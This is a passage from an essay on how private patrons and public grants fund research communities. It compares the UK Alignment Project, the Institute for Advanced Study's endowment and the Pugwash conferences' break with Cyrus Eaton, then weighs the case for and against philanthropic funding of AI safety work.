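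This makes the project a poor substitute for the EA Hotel or ML4Good. It doesn't pay for training, and career changers without a record of relevant work are unlikely to win a grant. But it was about as fast as a private funder. The institute announced the winners within seven months of opening applications, while a main SFF round takes six to eight months.

Public funding is not necessarily steadier than private funding. In February 2026 the government promised a second round of grants for that summer. The UK AI Security Institute later said on its *The Alignment Project* page that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Members of Parliament can ask a minister to explain such a change, and anyone can request the records under freedom of information law, whereas private donors have no equivalent obligation.

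### How the Institute for Advanced Study outgrew its founders

The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, New Jersey, houses visiting scholars, so it resembles a live-in community more than most universities do. Louis Bamberger and his sister Caroline Bamberger Fuld gave $5 million to start it in 1930, a year after selling their department store in Newark. They had wanted to found a Jewish medical college, but the education reformer Abraham Flexner helped change their minds, according to the Jewish Women's Archive's *Carrie Bamberger Frank Fuld*. At the institute, scholars could follow their curiosity without teaching duties or pressure for useful results.

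At first, the founders took a direct part in governance. They joined the board of trustees and brought their nephew and several advisers with them, though Flexner had hoped for more academics. They also promised further gifts, as JTA's *Bamberger and Sister Create $5,000,000 Endowment Fund* reported at the time, and the prospect of more money gives a founder influence even without a vote.

The Institute for Advanced Study became independent of the two donors because they kept their promise, making large gifts for the rest of their lives, and because it invested the money instead of spending it all. Its *Financial Statements and Report of Independent Certified Public Accountants* shows $1.25 billion in investments in June 2025. The institute spent $92.7 million that year, so its investments would cover more than 13 years of spending at that rate even if they earned nothing. Government grants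 came to only $5.3 million.

The Institute for Advanced Study still needs donors. Two other wealthy donors' organisations gave it $100 million, its largest gift since the founding one, and required it to raise the same amount from others within four years, according to Princeton Info's *Institute for Advanced Study Gets $100M*. Donors have also restricted how it can use about 63% of its net assets. An endowment protects researchers if a donor changes their mind, but it can also bind them to the wishes of donors who died long ago.

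Few live-in communities could soon fund themselves from an endowment. An institution that spends 4% of its investments each year needs investments worth 25 times its annual budget. The EA Hotel, with a stated 2026 budget of £270,000, would need £6.75 million, less than half of the £15 million that Effective Ventures spent on Wytham Abbey. MATS would need more than $500 million to replace its 2025 donations.

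A small permanent fund for people who disagree with the current donors would be valuable because those donors could be wrong about when AI will transform the world. Many AI safety donors expect this within a decade or two and would object that money set aside for 2060 may arrive too late to help, which is a good reason not to endow everything.

### Pugwash and Cyrus Eaton

The Pugwash conferences had a more difficult break with their patron. From 1957 they brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear weapons. Sachse (2020), in *Patronage Impossible*, explains that the industrialist Cyrus Eaton first offered to pay in 1955, if the scientists met at his lodge in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who was organising the first meeting, found this unacceptable. He and the physicist Joseph Rotblat agreed only after the Suez crisis ruined a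 plan to meet in India, and they insisted on keeping the conference separate from Eaton's other activities.

Eaton paid for the first two conferences and much of the administration. His assistant, Betty Royon, and her staff typed papers overnight, produced the proceedings and sent a questionnaire to 35,000 scientists. Eaton didn't control the programme, but in interviews he mixed discussion of the scientists' meetings with his own calls for friendship with the Soviet Union. Some American participants feared for their reputations. In 1959 he urged the organisers to endorse Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's disarmament proposals, and one of them replied that the conferences would lose their influence if they took sides.

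In 1960, after a news report described the next Pugwash conference as Cyrus Eaton's, three American organisers announced that he could no longer fund the conferences and could attend only as a guest. The scientists' leaders also wrote an official history that reduced his role to money and logistics, according to *Pugwash scientists' conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the clash of internationalisms, 1954–1961*. But they kept the name Pugwash, which people already knew.

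They had already held one conference without Eaton's money or staff, in Austria in July 1959, and Rotblat thought it went less well because it was poorly organised. The next month they were back at Eaton's lodge. After the final break, the American group estimated that it needed $50,000 for 1963 (roughly $500,000 in 2019 dollars), but in most years it managed on about half that. Karnofsky (2019) reports in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* that the group was close to insolvency for much of the decade.

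The Ford Foundation began giving substantial help in the mid-1960s. It had refused earlier, partly because Eaton had made the conferences seem too political and partly because he appeared to be paying for everything. A rich patron can therefore make other donors less necessary and harder to find. By Habryka's account, Lightcone had nearly the reverse problem with Good Ventures.

Pugwash still seems to have achieved a lot. Some people closely involved in negotiating the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests credited it directly, and it shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Rotblat. Leaving Eaton may have helped, because government advisers could attend without appearing to support his politics. It's hard to be sure, since the Kennedy administration, which took office in 1961, was also more open to such meetings.

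### The case for private patrons and the case against

Coefficient Giving argues that philanthropy can support long-term work that markets and governments overlook. AI safety is a good example. In 2009, donors paid for people to live and work together in Santa Clara, 16 years before the British government launched the Alignment Project. Few university departments or public agencies at the time would have paid amateurs from a website to think about human extinction, but a private donor could decide to do so without persuading anyone else.

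Private donors can also act fast. A public fund that pays in arrears could have done little for the EA Hotel when it needed its emergency grant. Private money also gives some protection from politics. If a government stopped all funding for AI safety, as the Trump administration did with most of Harvard's research grants, donors could keep funding part of the field.

The same freedom lets patrons make expensive mistakes. Effective Ventures sold Wytham Abbey for about £9 million less than it had paid, and dozens of charities planned their work around Bankman-Fried's promises. People who argue for private patrons tend to remember the early bets that paid off. Coefficient Giving commissioned the review of Pugwash, and any large funder benefits from stories of successful philanthropy. A fair assessment would also count the neglected ideas that donors supported for years and that turned out to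 have little merit.

Another objection is that private funding is undemocratic. If a tax deduction saves a donor 35 cents on each dollar, a $1 million gift costs the public $350,000 in lost revenue, but the donor alone decides where the gift goes. Giving donors this control is harder to defend when the money affects how the world prepares for a technology that could affect everyone than when it funds an art museum. If donors back research that accidentally speeds up dangerous AI, people who never agreed to the risk will share the consequences without being able to vote the donors out.

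Still, the public didn't elect the managers of AI companies either, and governments were slow to take an interest. If private donors left and nobody replaced them, companies would do a larger share of the research. The objection is also much weaker against Colbourn's £130,000 hotel than against a couple who supply most of the money for a whole field, because a bad decision on the hotel's scale harms few people and other donors can ignore it.

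Large donors could reduce their power over researchers without giving up the choice of what to fund. For example, they could pay for several years at once and promise a final year of funding to any programme they stop supporting. For MATS, a final year at the 2025 level would cost Good Ventures about $20 million, or 0.2% of its roughly $10 billion. Staff could then publish something the donors disliked and still have a year to find new ones.
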